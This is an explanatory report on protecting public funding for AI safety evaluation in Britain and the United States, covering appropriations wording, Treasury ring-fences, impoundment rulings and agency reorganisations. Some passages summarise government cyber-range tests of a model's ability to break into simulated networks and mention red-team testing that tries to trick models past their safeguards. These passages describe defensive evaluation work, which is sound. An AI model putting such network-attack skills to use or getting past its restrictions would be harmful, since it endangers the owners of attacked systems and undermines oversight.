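# Protecting public funding for AI safety evaluation from competition with research budgets

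## Safety evaluation and the public budgets that pay for it

Safety evaluation means testing a particular AI system for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies and weaknesses in its safeguards. Developers test their own systems, and since 2023 governments have paid for such testing too, largely from budgets that also support scientific research, including research that makes AI more capable. A government that wants the testing to continue can weigh it against other programmes each year, or it can ring-fence the money by adopting a rule against spending it on anything else.

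Britain's public testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic research on AI safety, and passing information between government, companies and researchers. Under the same paper, AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for companies' decisions to release their systems.

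The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the 2027 budget papers use the earlier name. It manages voluntary testing agreements with AI developers and examines foreign models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute sets out its duties and nobody in government or industry has to act on its findings. It also has no permanent leader, and the head of NIST serves as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House,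 according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### What an evaluation body does with its money

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems, and AISI tested it. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so access depends on the developer's consent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from inside the institute, reports that Anthropic supplied two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model.

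Most of the work on the tests predated the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes testing that began in 2023 with questions typed into a chat window. Staff then moved to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because those exercises test one skill at a time, the institute also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks in which a model can attempt a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

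Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer checkpoint later became the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges. A test result can go out of date when a new version of the model appears, and the institute then has to pay for the test again.

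Running the tests takes a great deal of computing power. A model reads and writes in tokens, short fragments of text, and uses more of them the longer it works at a problem. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts by one model at that one range could use up to a billion. The flag exercises add more. The suite in the study by McFadyen and colleagues has 71 tasks, each run five times with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of about 18 billion tokens per model. Actual use is lower, since a run can stop once the model has the flag.

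A small token allowance would give a misleading result. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with token allowances between ten and a thousand times the usual ones. In cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and some software work, scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point, and newer models tended to score higher at the large allowances. A tester with a fixed, modest allowance therefore risks understating each new generation by more than the last. On some of the task sets, the extra tokens helped much less. McFadyen and colleagues work for a body that would benefit from a larger testing budget, but they publish their method in enough detail for others to check it. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so even that score is a lower bound.

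The last expense is reporting. AISI published its results within weeks, along with reasons for caution: the ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. It also advised firms on security updates, access controls and logging. Some reporting goes directly to ministers. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the institute's directors, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that no reliable evidence shows present safety techniques will be enough for much more capable systems. By contrast, Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration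 stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which public money pays for.

Safety evaluation is a recurring expense because tests become less useful as models improve. AISI expects that cyber ranges without defences will soon fail to separate the strongest models from one another, and its next task is to build ranges with monitoring and live incident response.

### One model, four questions

Money for "AI safety" can pay for different kinds of work, and the differences matter when someone proposes to reserve it. For example, the work might concern Mythos Preview and break-ins at companies.

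Hazard assessment estimates what harm a model with these skills could cause, and under what conditions. It requires knowing how many firms run networks as weak as the simulated one, how an attacker would get the first foothold, and how much damage a successful intrusion would do. Much of this depends on the state of the world's computers rather than on the model. AISI's plan to track how AI-assisted attacks fare against real systems is part of this work.

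Safety evaluation focuses on one particular system. Here, evaluators need to know whether Mythos Preview can take over the network and whether its safeguards stop a user who tells it to. The Last Ones provides evidence on the first question. The second needs separate tests, in which staff try to persuade or trick the model into ignoring its restrictions.

Mitigation researchers assume the answer is worrying and study how a developer could train a model to reliably refuse such requests, or how a network's owner could catch the attack in progress. AISI also funds some of this work. Through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, the UK government offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

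Capability research would use the same model to look for ways to help its successor make longer plans, write code with fewer mistakes and discover flaws more quickly. It also includes applying AI in new ways, and public money for it is plentiful. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts direct AI spending by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most British public research money, at £1.6 billion over four years. The document's examples of earlier work include a system that detects faults on the railways and an atlas for analysing brain scans.

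Some projects fall into more than one of these categories, and institutions often do. AISI's founding paper lists evaluation and safety research as separate functions of the same body, and the AI Security Institute describes more than £15 million in research grants alongside its testing. The institute's budget therefore covers more than evaluation, and a minister could keep the total intact while the testing shrank and the grants grew.

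### How the money arrives in Washington and London

An American agency needs two kinds of law, an authorisation and an appropriation. An authorisation establishes a programme or permits it to continue, and often names a sum that Congress may later provide, but the appropriation supplies the money. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, and a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million, the most that a House procedural rule allowed. According to Transformer, CAISI's actual appropriation for the year is $10 million, topped up by a loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology.

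An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend money. The President sends Congress a budget request each year, but Congress decides the amounts itself. One annual act funds NIST, the Justice Department and the main science agencies. It divides NIST's money into three accounts: laboratory research and services, help for manufacturers, and buildings. CAISI has no account of its own. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, places the centre in the research account, within a programme for "critical and emerging technology" that also covers quantum science and biotechnology.

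After Congress appropriates the money, the agency writes a spending plan that divides each account among programmes, usually with guidance from the explanatory statement that Congress attaches to the act. The agency then obligates the money, which means committing the government to pay, for instance by hiring an engineer or signing a contract for cloud computing. Any money it has not obligated by the deadline lapses. A generous appropriation can therefore produce very little testing if the plan gives the centre a small share or if officials cannot hire and sign contracts in time.

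In Britain the executive makes most of the choices, and for longer periods. The Treasury begins with a spending review, which sets departmental budgets for several years. The 2025 review gave public research and development £86 billion over the four financial years from April 2026, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Each department then receives a settlement, which states how much it may spend and the main commitments attached to the money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's funding was part of a £2 billion commitment in DSIT's settlement to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also funds more public computing power and a unit to support British AI companies.

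The final step is DSIT's internal allocation. In its research and development plans to 2029/2030, DSIT (2025) divided most of a £58.5 billion budget among its partner organisations and gave AISI £60 million a year. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) notes that this was the first multi-year budget since 2022.

A four-year figure is still only a plan, because Parliament votes the money annually and ministers revise it along the way. During 2025–26 DSIT passed a net £65 million to other departments and received an extra £141 million for an investment in the satellite company Eutelsat. AISI has gained from the same flexibility. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The same package added £60 million to a state fund that invests in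 British AI firms.

### Where evaluation competes with research

Competition within a single account is easiest to see at NIST. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $17 million more for AI within the emerging technology programme, nearly all of it to expand CAISI. In the same programme it requested $28 million less for quantum science and $19 million less for biotechnology. Congress may ignore these requests, and the House Science Committee does not claim that one change paid for the other. But the three fields together would lose $30 million, so the AI increase would be an obvious source of money for any official who wanted to spare the quantum laboratories. This request favours evaluation, but a later administration could reverse the numbers without changing the structure of the account.

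In Britain, AISI competes for money with programmes across its whole department, DSIT. One DSIT table lists the allocations for AISI, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, and UKRI's is about 160 times AISI's. The department also reserves the right to move money from programmes that underspend, cut investments that disappoint, and "double down" on those that will drive growth or deliver impact. These criteria suit research that leads to a commercial product better than they suit evaluation, because a year of tests that finds nothing alarming may be money well spent but produces little growth. DSIT seems to expect different things of ARIA and AISI. According to the table's notes, it will look for chances to raise ARIA's allocation if good opportunities arise, while AISI's money is there "to maintain current operations".

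Evaluation and research also compete for computing power and skilled people, which a budget only partly controls. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised the institute priority on the same public supercomputers that other researchers would use, so a biologist, for example, cannot use the hours that go to a cyber range. If newer models need ever larger token budgets before they show what they can do, evaluators will want more of those hours. Evaluation bodies also recruit from the same pool of experts as AI companies and universities. AISI's senior staff have included former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Few people can design a 32-step attack on a realistic network, and those who can could also work for an AI company or a university laboratory.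 Reserved money helps an evaluation body make them an offer, but it does not increase their number, and in the American system money for posts that stay vacant may lapse.

Someone already makes the choice at each of these points, whether a NIST director dividing an account, a DSIT minister allocating funds or the manager of a supercomputer's queue. They know their programmes and can shift resources when a project stalls or an unexpected model appears. The extra £120 million for AISI came from this kind of discretion. A ring-fence would remove some of that discretion, so the question is whether reserving money for evaluation produces better results than leaving the choice to budget holders. The argument for reserving it has to be that budget holders tend to undervalue evaluation, or that intermittent funding does unusual damage to a team and a set of tests that took three years to build. But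 nobody writing a rule in advance can know what next year's best use of the money will be.

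## Forms of budget protection and what each one prevents

A government can reserve money for evaluation in many ways, from a promise in a press release to an institution with its own entry in an appropriations act. These arrangements differ in which of four things they prevent: an official spending the money on something else, the government cutting the total the next year, the executive withholding money that the legislature has approved, and someone redirecting or closing the body that does the work while the money stays. The last is easy to miss because if a minister disbanded a testing team and paid a consultancy the same sum to write reports, the budget for "AI evaluation" would look unchanged.

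### From a pledge to a separate institution

A public pledge is an organisation's announcement that it will spend a certain amount on a purpose, and nobody has the right to enforce it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, over four years. OpenAI gave no timetable and did not explain publicly how it would count the 20%. The team's work was mitigation research rather than evaluation, but a pledge to fund testing would have had the same weaknesses.

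In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune, relying on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team's share of computing power never came close to 20%. Those sources may have had grievances, but outsiders had no accounts to check their claims against, and the researchers had nobody to appeal to. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew, because the promise covered only the computing power secured by 2023.

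A ceiling, usually worded "up to", is the most that an official may spend on a purpose, so an official can comply by spending nothing. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), the appropriations act for fiscal year 2026, lets NIST spend at most $5,000 of its research account on official receptions. A floor, usually worded "no less than", is the least that an official must spend. The same act gives the International Trade Administration $582 million and requires it to spend at least $16.4 million of that on enforcing duties against unfairly cheap or subsidised Chinese goods.

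A set-aside is a floor set as a percentage of a larger budget. For example, Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes a congressional request that NASA commit at least 3.2% of its external research spending to small businesses. The reserved sum grows and shrinks with the larger budget.

A separate budget line sets aside a sum for a named programme. NIST's $212 million account for industrial technology consists of two such lines, $175 million for a network of centres that advise manufacturers and $37 million for a group of manufacturing institutes. NIST's director cannot move money from one to the other.

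A multi-year settlement is a government's commitment to a budget for several years, such as DSIT's plans to 2029/30. It allows a team to sign longer contracts and hire people who would not move for a one-year job, but ministers can still reopen it. Some American appropriations provide weaker protection by making money "available until expended". An agency can carry that money into later years but has no promise of more.

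A levy is a compulsory charge on firms, with the proceeds reserved by law for a particular purpose. The fees that fund the US patent office work similarly, although they pay for a service. Congress lets the office spend up to $4.956 billion this year, expects fees to cover the full amount, and forbids anyone else to use them. The office still needs Congress's permission to spend each year, and its income falls if applications fall.

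The strongest form is a separate institution with its own founding statute and its own appropriation. Small bodies can qualify. As introduced, the 2026 act gives the Marine Mammal Commission its own heading and $4.3 million (Bill Sponsor, *House Bill 6938*, 2026), less than half the highest amount that Congress suggested for CAISI.

The table describes floors, set-asides, budget lines and levies in their strongest form, written into statute. The same wording in a press release would only be a pledge, so the order of the rows is approximate.

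| Form | Can the money be spent on something else? | Can the total be cut next year? | Can the executive withhold it? | Can the body be redirected or closed while the money stays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling ("up to") | Yes, all of it | Yes | Yes, by spending it elsewhere in the account | Yes |
| Floor ("no less than") | Only the part above the floor | Yes | US: not lawfully, outside narrow exceptions. UK: yes | Yes, unless the floor names the body |
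| Percentage set-aside | Not the reserved share | Yes, along with the larger budget | As for a floor | Yes, unless the rule names the body |
| Separate budget line | Only under a legal power to transfer it | Yes | As for a floor | Often: the line fixes a purpose, not a staff |
| Multi-year settlement | Yes, unless the Treasury has ring-fenced it | Yes, at a political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Reserved levy | No | Yes, if income falls or legislators restrict its use | Depends on who controls access to the proceeds | Yes, unless the law names the body |
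| Separate institution with its own appropriation | No | Yes | As for a floor | Closing it takes a law, but leaders can change its work and staff |

No form of budget protection prevents a cut next year, because one legislature cannot stop the next from reversing its decision. A levy comes closest, since a government that wanted to cut the funding would have to change the charge or block access to the proceeds, and the firms that pay the levy would notice.

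### Statutory text and the statement beside it

An American appropriations act is law. The appropriations committees publish an explanatory statement alongside it, which sets out in much finer detail how they expect agencies to divide the money. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Appropriations Bills* states that these statements do not legally bind agencies.

Congress can make part of a statement binding by referring to it in the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* calls this exception incorporation by reference. The 2026 act uses it often. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, must spend $4.86 billion "for the purposes and in the amounts specified in the tables" of the statement. The same condition applies to the $400 million for economic development grants. The part of the act that funds the Interior Department (Congressional Record, 2026) gives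 legal force to a table of land purchases and to the statement's procedures for moving money between programmes.

The heading for NIST's research account refers to the statement once, for local projects chosen by members of Congress. These projects receive $405.3 million, in the amounts listed in the statement, and NIST may not transfer that money for any other purpose. The rest of the account, about $844 million, is a lump sum with no line for AI or CAISI.

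Section 4 of the act gives the whole explanatory statement the same effect as a joint statement from a conference committee, the group that settles differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill. Such a joint statement does not bind agencies, so section 4 does not make the figures in the explanatory statement compulsory. If it did, Congress would have had no need to incorporate NOAA's tables separately.

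The leading case on lump sums is *Lincoln v. Vigil*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1993. The Indian Health Service had run a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress knew of the programme but had never appropriated money for it by name. In 1985 the service closed it and moved the staff to a nationwide effort, and families sued. The justices held that courts could not review the decision, because Congress leaves agencies to judge how to divide a lump sum among permitted purposes. They added that expectations in committee reports do not create legal requirements. An agency must still obey any restriction in the statute itself, and it may face political consequences if it ignores the committees.

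CAISI is in much the same position as the children's programme. It has no founding statute, its money comes from a lump sum, and the only congressional instruction about its share is in a document that courts will not enforce.

### The floor for AI and the ceiling for CAISI

Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's "ongoing AI research and measurement science efforts". Of that, "up to" $10 million is to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI, "to advance AI research, standards, and testing". Taken at face value, this wording sets a minimum for NIST's AI spending but only a maximum for CAISI, so NIST could comply while giving CAISI nothing. If NIST spent exactly $55 million, at least $45 million would have to go to AI work outside the centre. If it found another $20 million for AI, none of the extra could go to CAISI once the centre had its $10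 million.

The list of purposes is also broad, with research and standards ahead of testing, so CAISI could receive the full $10 million and spend it all on writing technical standards. The floor protects a large and varied AI programme, and NIST can choose whether that includes safety evaluation.

The words "up to $10 million" set a maximum for CAISI's funding, but readers often take the figure as a guaranteed amount. In a letter asking Congress for more money, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, and Transformer similarly described it as the centre's appropriation. If Congress responded to such a request by doubling the figure but kept the words "up to", CAISI might not receive any more money.

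Neither phrase legally binds NIST, because the act does not contain or incorporate them. NIST could lawfully spend $40 million on AI, or $15 million on CAISI. However, section 505 of the act requires an agency to notify the appropriations committees 30 days before it reprogrammes money (moves it between activities) to close a programme, relocate employees, rename an office, or cut an activity's funding by 5%. This gives Congress a chance to object before a team is disbanded, but it does not give the committees a veto.

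Agencies usually behave as if the committees had more power than this. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 statement forbids agencies to reduce any listed programme without the committees' prior approval. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) casts doubt on the legality of such committee vetoes, but the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* describes how they survived it, and agencies still frequently ask permission before shifting money. An official who defies the committees still has to ask them for next year's budget. This protects a programme as long as the committees want it and the administration wants to stay on good terms with them.

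NIST's managers are currently providing some protection themselves. In March 2026, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) reported in *NIST Budget Update* that funding for NIST's laboratory programmes had fallen by $13.25 million from the year before. They planned to spare "critical and emerging technology" work, the programme that contains CAISI, and spread the cut across other areas. By the tests above, this is a public pledge, and it would not stop a manager from moving CAISI's money to quantum or biotechnology work in the same programme.

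Congress could have reserved money for CAISI by adding one clause to the act: "of which not less than $10,000,000 shall be for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation". NIST could not then have lawfully spent that money on its other laboratories, but it could still have directed the centre towards standards and away from testing, unless Congress had named testing too.

### When the executive withholds the money

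The Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money without an appropriation, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* treats as central to Congress's control of public funds. After Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 to address a separate issue, whether a President has to spend the money Congress provides.

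The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, monitors compliance with the Impoundment Control Act. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the President must send Congress a special message before withholding money. He may defer spending only to provide for contingencies, to make savings when requirements change or operations become more efficient, or as another law allows, so he may not defer it because he dislikes a programme. A deferral cannot last beyond the end of the fiscal year. To cancel money permanently, he must propose a rescission. He may then withhold the sum for 45 days of congressional session, but must release it if Congress has not passed a law cancelling it by then.

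The Trump administration tested these limits in 2025. GAO found in *Department of Energy* (2025) that the department had broken the act by delaying a grant programme for schools for policy reasons. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* describes a similar finding on Head Start, a preschool programme that paid out about 65% as much from mid-January to mid-April as in the same months of 2024. GAO also found a second breach in that case, because the law behind Head Start requires payment in most circumstances and the act does not allow the President to withhold money that another law orders the government to spend. This is a good reason for a statute on evaluation funding to say that the government "shall" spend the money.

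Separate budget lines did not guarantee prompt payment at FEMA, the US disaster agency. Congress gives FEMA a series of line-item amounts, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025), but executive directives disrupted them. Hoptown Chronicle's *Watchdog agency says Trump violated law for sixth time* reports that FEMA unlawfully withheld or delayed money for food and shelter programmes, the sixth violation GAO found that year.

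The case of the Institute of Museum and Library Services is more worrying for anyone who would rely on a separate institution. After Congress appropriated money for the institute, an executive order directed it to reduce its operations. GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) concluded that the institute had unlawfully withheld grants and other funds.

GAO's conclusions do not release the money. GAO can sue, but has rarely done so, and others may not be able to. In August 2025 the administration proposed to cancel about $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late that the 45 days would run past 30 September, when much of the money expired. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money while the case continued, and indicated that the 1974 act probably barred the groups' claim. The order was provisional, but it makes court enforcement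 an unreliable way to protect a testing programme's budget.

Money in NIST's research account is available until expended, so an administration cannot make it lapse by waiting for the end of the year, but delay can still do harm. The President signed the 2026 act on 23 January, and Congress asked agencies for spending plans within 45 days, by 9 March. On 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, NIST's slides still showed its plan under review in the executive branch. A slow review is not in itself an impoundment, but a centre will struggle to hire anyone until it knows its share.

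The 1974 act has a larger gap for a small evaluator inside a big account, because it concerns money that the government fails to spend. If NIST closed CAISI and spent the whole lump sum on permitted work in chemistry and physics, it would have withheld nothing. The act can also leave staff unprotected. The newsletter Migrant Insider reported in *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster—But Other Trump Funding Blocks Don’t* that GAO found no impoundment when the Department of Homeland Security carried out mass layoffs at three internal oversight offices. Layoffs to save money are lawful under the act if the agency spends the savings on other allowable expenses, and the department seemed to be spending the offices' full appropriations.

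### Treasury ring-fences in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the Impoundment Control Act. Parliament approves a set of Estimates for each department, and the resulting law permits spending up to the limits in them, so a minister can legally spend less. The protection that does exist comes mainly from Treasury rules in two manuals, *Managing Public Money* and the *Consolidated Budgeting Guidance*.

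The Treasury divides departmental budgets into resource spending, for day-to-day costs, and capital spending, for investment. Most research and development counts as capital, and a department generally needs the Treasury's agreement to spend capital money on day-to-day costs. The Treasury can also ring-fence a sum within either budget. The department then has to ask before using the money for anything else, and usually cannot keep any it does not need for the stated purpose.

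Officials call moving money between headings in an Estimate "virement". A department can make many such moves within one spending limit without returning to Parliament, subject to Treasury rules. It needs a Supplementary Estimate to raise a limit or to spend on something outside the description of its work that Parliament approved. Parliament normally votes on Supplementary Estimates near the end of the financial year.

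A Treasury ring-fence protects a programme from its own department. It offers little protection from the Treasury, which can waive the rule or reduce the sum at the next spending review. Courts are unlikely to intervene, because the ring-fence is a condition one part of the executive imposes on another.

What a ring-fence covers matters as much as how strong it is. A ring-fence around all research and development would stop DSIT from spending the money on office costs, but DSIT could still move AISI's share to UKRI. The coalition government's 2010 ring-fence for science had a similar limit. It protected £4.6 billion a year in cash terms for research programmes, but the government left out most capital spending on laboratories and equipment and cut that spending heavily. Inflation then reduced what the protected money could buy.

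Parliament can also protect a body without protecting its budget. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 bars ministers from using regulations to dissolve ARIA, the high-risk research funder, for ten years after it passed, but they can reduce ARIA's grant at any spending review. AISI has no such act, so ministers could change its name and emphasis in February 2025 without legislation. They could also merge it into another unit without legislation, even if its £60 million a year stayed in the department's plan.

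## How well present AI evaluation budgets are protected

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new British Prime Minister, broke up DSIT and moved AISI into the centre of government. Three months later his Chancellor gave AISI another £120 million. The move, the increase and a four-year budget all came within about a year, and none came from a statute about AISI. In the US, CAISI's budget has hardly changed in three years. The administration now wants to more than double it, but Congress has not decided.

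### The British money since 2023

AISI began as a taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in 2023. This was start-up money that didn't cover a fixed number of years, so any annual figure derived from it would be a guess. The June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, as Civil Service World reported, and DSIT later divided this into £60 million for each of the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

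DSIT's figure for 2025–26 was £66 million, so the settlement began with a 9% cut and then held the budget at £60 million a year in cash terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy about 6% less than the first. Over the same period, UKRI's annual budget grows by 13% and ARIA's more than doubles. AISI is the only organisation in DSIT's table with less money planned for 2029–30 than it had in 2025–26. Britain's payments to EU programmes also fall, partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is ending. The settlement gave AISI's managers a known budget to plan around, but AISI will be able to do less with a flat budget because its tests need more computing power with each generation of models.

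Even that number could be revised. The Local Government Association's briefing *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) notes that the government announced a 0.5% cut to departmental budgets for 2028–29, relative to the spending review. If the cut were spread evenly, AISI would lose only £300,000, but ministers had changed a multi-year plan within six months of publishing it.

By contrast, the October 2026 Budget included the additional £120 million that HM Treasury had announced a few days beforehand, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms. The Treasury did not state how many years the money covers, though it did for other items in the package, such as the £23 million "over the next three years" for the AI Economics Institute.

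AISI's annual budget depends heavily on the unstated period that the £120 million covers. If it covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, AISI will have £100 million a year. If it covers all four years of the settlement, AISI will have an average of £90 million a year. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, its budget will rise to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million, which would suit buying computing equipment much better than hiring staff. In each case the four-year total rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million.

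The money does seem to be new to AISI. The Treasury calls it "additional", and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) contrasts the new money for AI security with the Budget's quantum funding, which it describes as repackaged. techUK, a trade association, had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission and was pleased with the result, but it was still willing to criticise the quantum funding. Neither source shows whether the Treasury found the £120 million by giving less to other research.

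### AISI leaves the research department

The official statements confirm the July reorganisation but name different destinations for AISI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). The two overlap because the OPMC is a new body combining the Prime Minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, quotes the ministerial statement that the changes would take practical effect immediately "where possible".

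The fact sheet places science and innovation under a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade but does not name UKRI. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that a minister, Ruth Anderson, told the Lords that UKRI would join the new department and that its £9.22 billion budget would continue. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, had asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum, and warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months. In Computer Weekly's account, Anderson confirmed where AISI would go but gave no similar assurance about its budget.

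The move protects AISI's money in one respect, because AISI and UKRI now belong to different departments and a transfer between them would involve both departments and the Treasury. AISI's nearest competitors for funding are now the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which promotes growth and adoption, and the programme to spread AI through the civil service. The official statements mention no ring-fence protecting AISI's budget from either.

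Ministers can still cut AISI's budget, merge the institute or move it again. The department that published its four-year plan is disappearing. When the government presents its Supplementary Estimates, Parliament should be able to see how much money has been transferred with the institute.

Reorganisation has costs regardless of what happens to the budget. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argues that a restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay alignment and lost productivity. She also points out that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments. Her estimate is for whole departments, and a self-contained team of researchers may escape most of the disruption. Still, a rule that reserved AISI's £60 million would not have protected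 its staff from this disruption.

### Three flat years at CAISI

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In September 2024, before the centre changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its emphasis, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described its funding as "a maximum of $10 million" in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*.

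NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives CAISI an existing base of $11 million, $1 million above the ceiling in the congressional statement. Inflation does not explain the difference, because NIST adjusted its AI budget by less than 2%. The agency may be counting other AI money that it assigns to the centre, which is lawful because the statement is not binding.

NIST also appears to obligate its AI money slowly. In fiscal 2025 Congress provided $51.0 million for the agency's AI work, and NIST obligated $38.2 million of it, about 75%. In the same programme it obligated 97% of the money for quantum science and 98% of the money for biotechnology. Late contracts might explain the difference. Vacancies do not, since the three fields had about the same ratio of working staff to posts.

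| NIST field, fiscal 2025 | Appropriated | Obligated | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $51.0 million | $38.2 million | 75% |
| Quantum science | $62.0 million | $60.2 million | 97% |
| Biotechnology | $41.1 million | $40.2 million | 98% |

These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so CAISI's share of the underspending could be large or nil. NIST could carry the money forward, and it planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI in 2026 against $56.0 million of new money. But a year's delay is a serious problem for a testing body, because a model that CAISI could have examined in 2025 may have few users by the time the contract for computing power is ready.

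The 2026 funding also started slowly. On 16 June, with about 70% of the fiscal year gone, updated slides by Gates and Szakal still listed the spending plan as under executive review. The entry may have been out of date, but if it was current, NIST's managers had gone most of the year without an approved plan for dividing the money.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's slides. The formal submission gives a total of $27 million, apparently because it measures the increase from a different baseline. NIST's AI budget would rise to $73.0 million, which is $17.0 million above the 2026 level but only $16.1 million above that level adjusted for inflation. The slides' figure for CAISI appears to include the whole $17.0 million, about $0.9 million of which only covers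 rising costs across NIST's AI work.

CAISI's increase is the only programme increase in the NIST request. Funding for the agency's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, would fall 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The largest cut, $52.9 million, is to fundamental measurement science. CAISI's increase equals about a ninth of the reductions in the laboratory account, so most of them would occur without it. But CAISI's share of the laboratory budget would rise from 1.3% to 3.8%, and a unit that grows while others shrink is a more tempting place for the next director to seek savings.

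Under the submission, about $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of the most advanced models. CAISI would gain 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Salaries and benefits would take up a little under a third of the increase, and the rest would go to contracts, equipment and other running costs.

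The most senior technical posts would pay about $169,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to government for temporary "tours of duty". That may be realistic, but a team with high turnover has to keep recruiting, which makes dependable funding more important.

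NIST expects to publish four testing reports on advanced models in 2027 without the increase, or eight with it, rising to 12 a year by 2029. These targets could help Congress notice if CAISI kept its money but did less testing. But they are only useful if the centre can publish, and the administration reportedly stopped it from doing so in June. The submission also says the investment should speed up American innovation and secure dominance over foreign competitors. A future head of the centre could cite those aims to justify much work that is not safety evaluation.

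### The undecided appropriation

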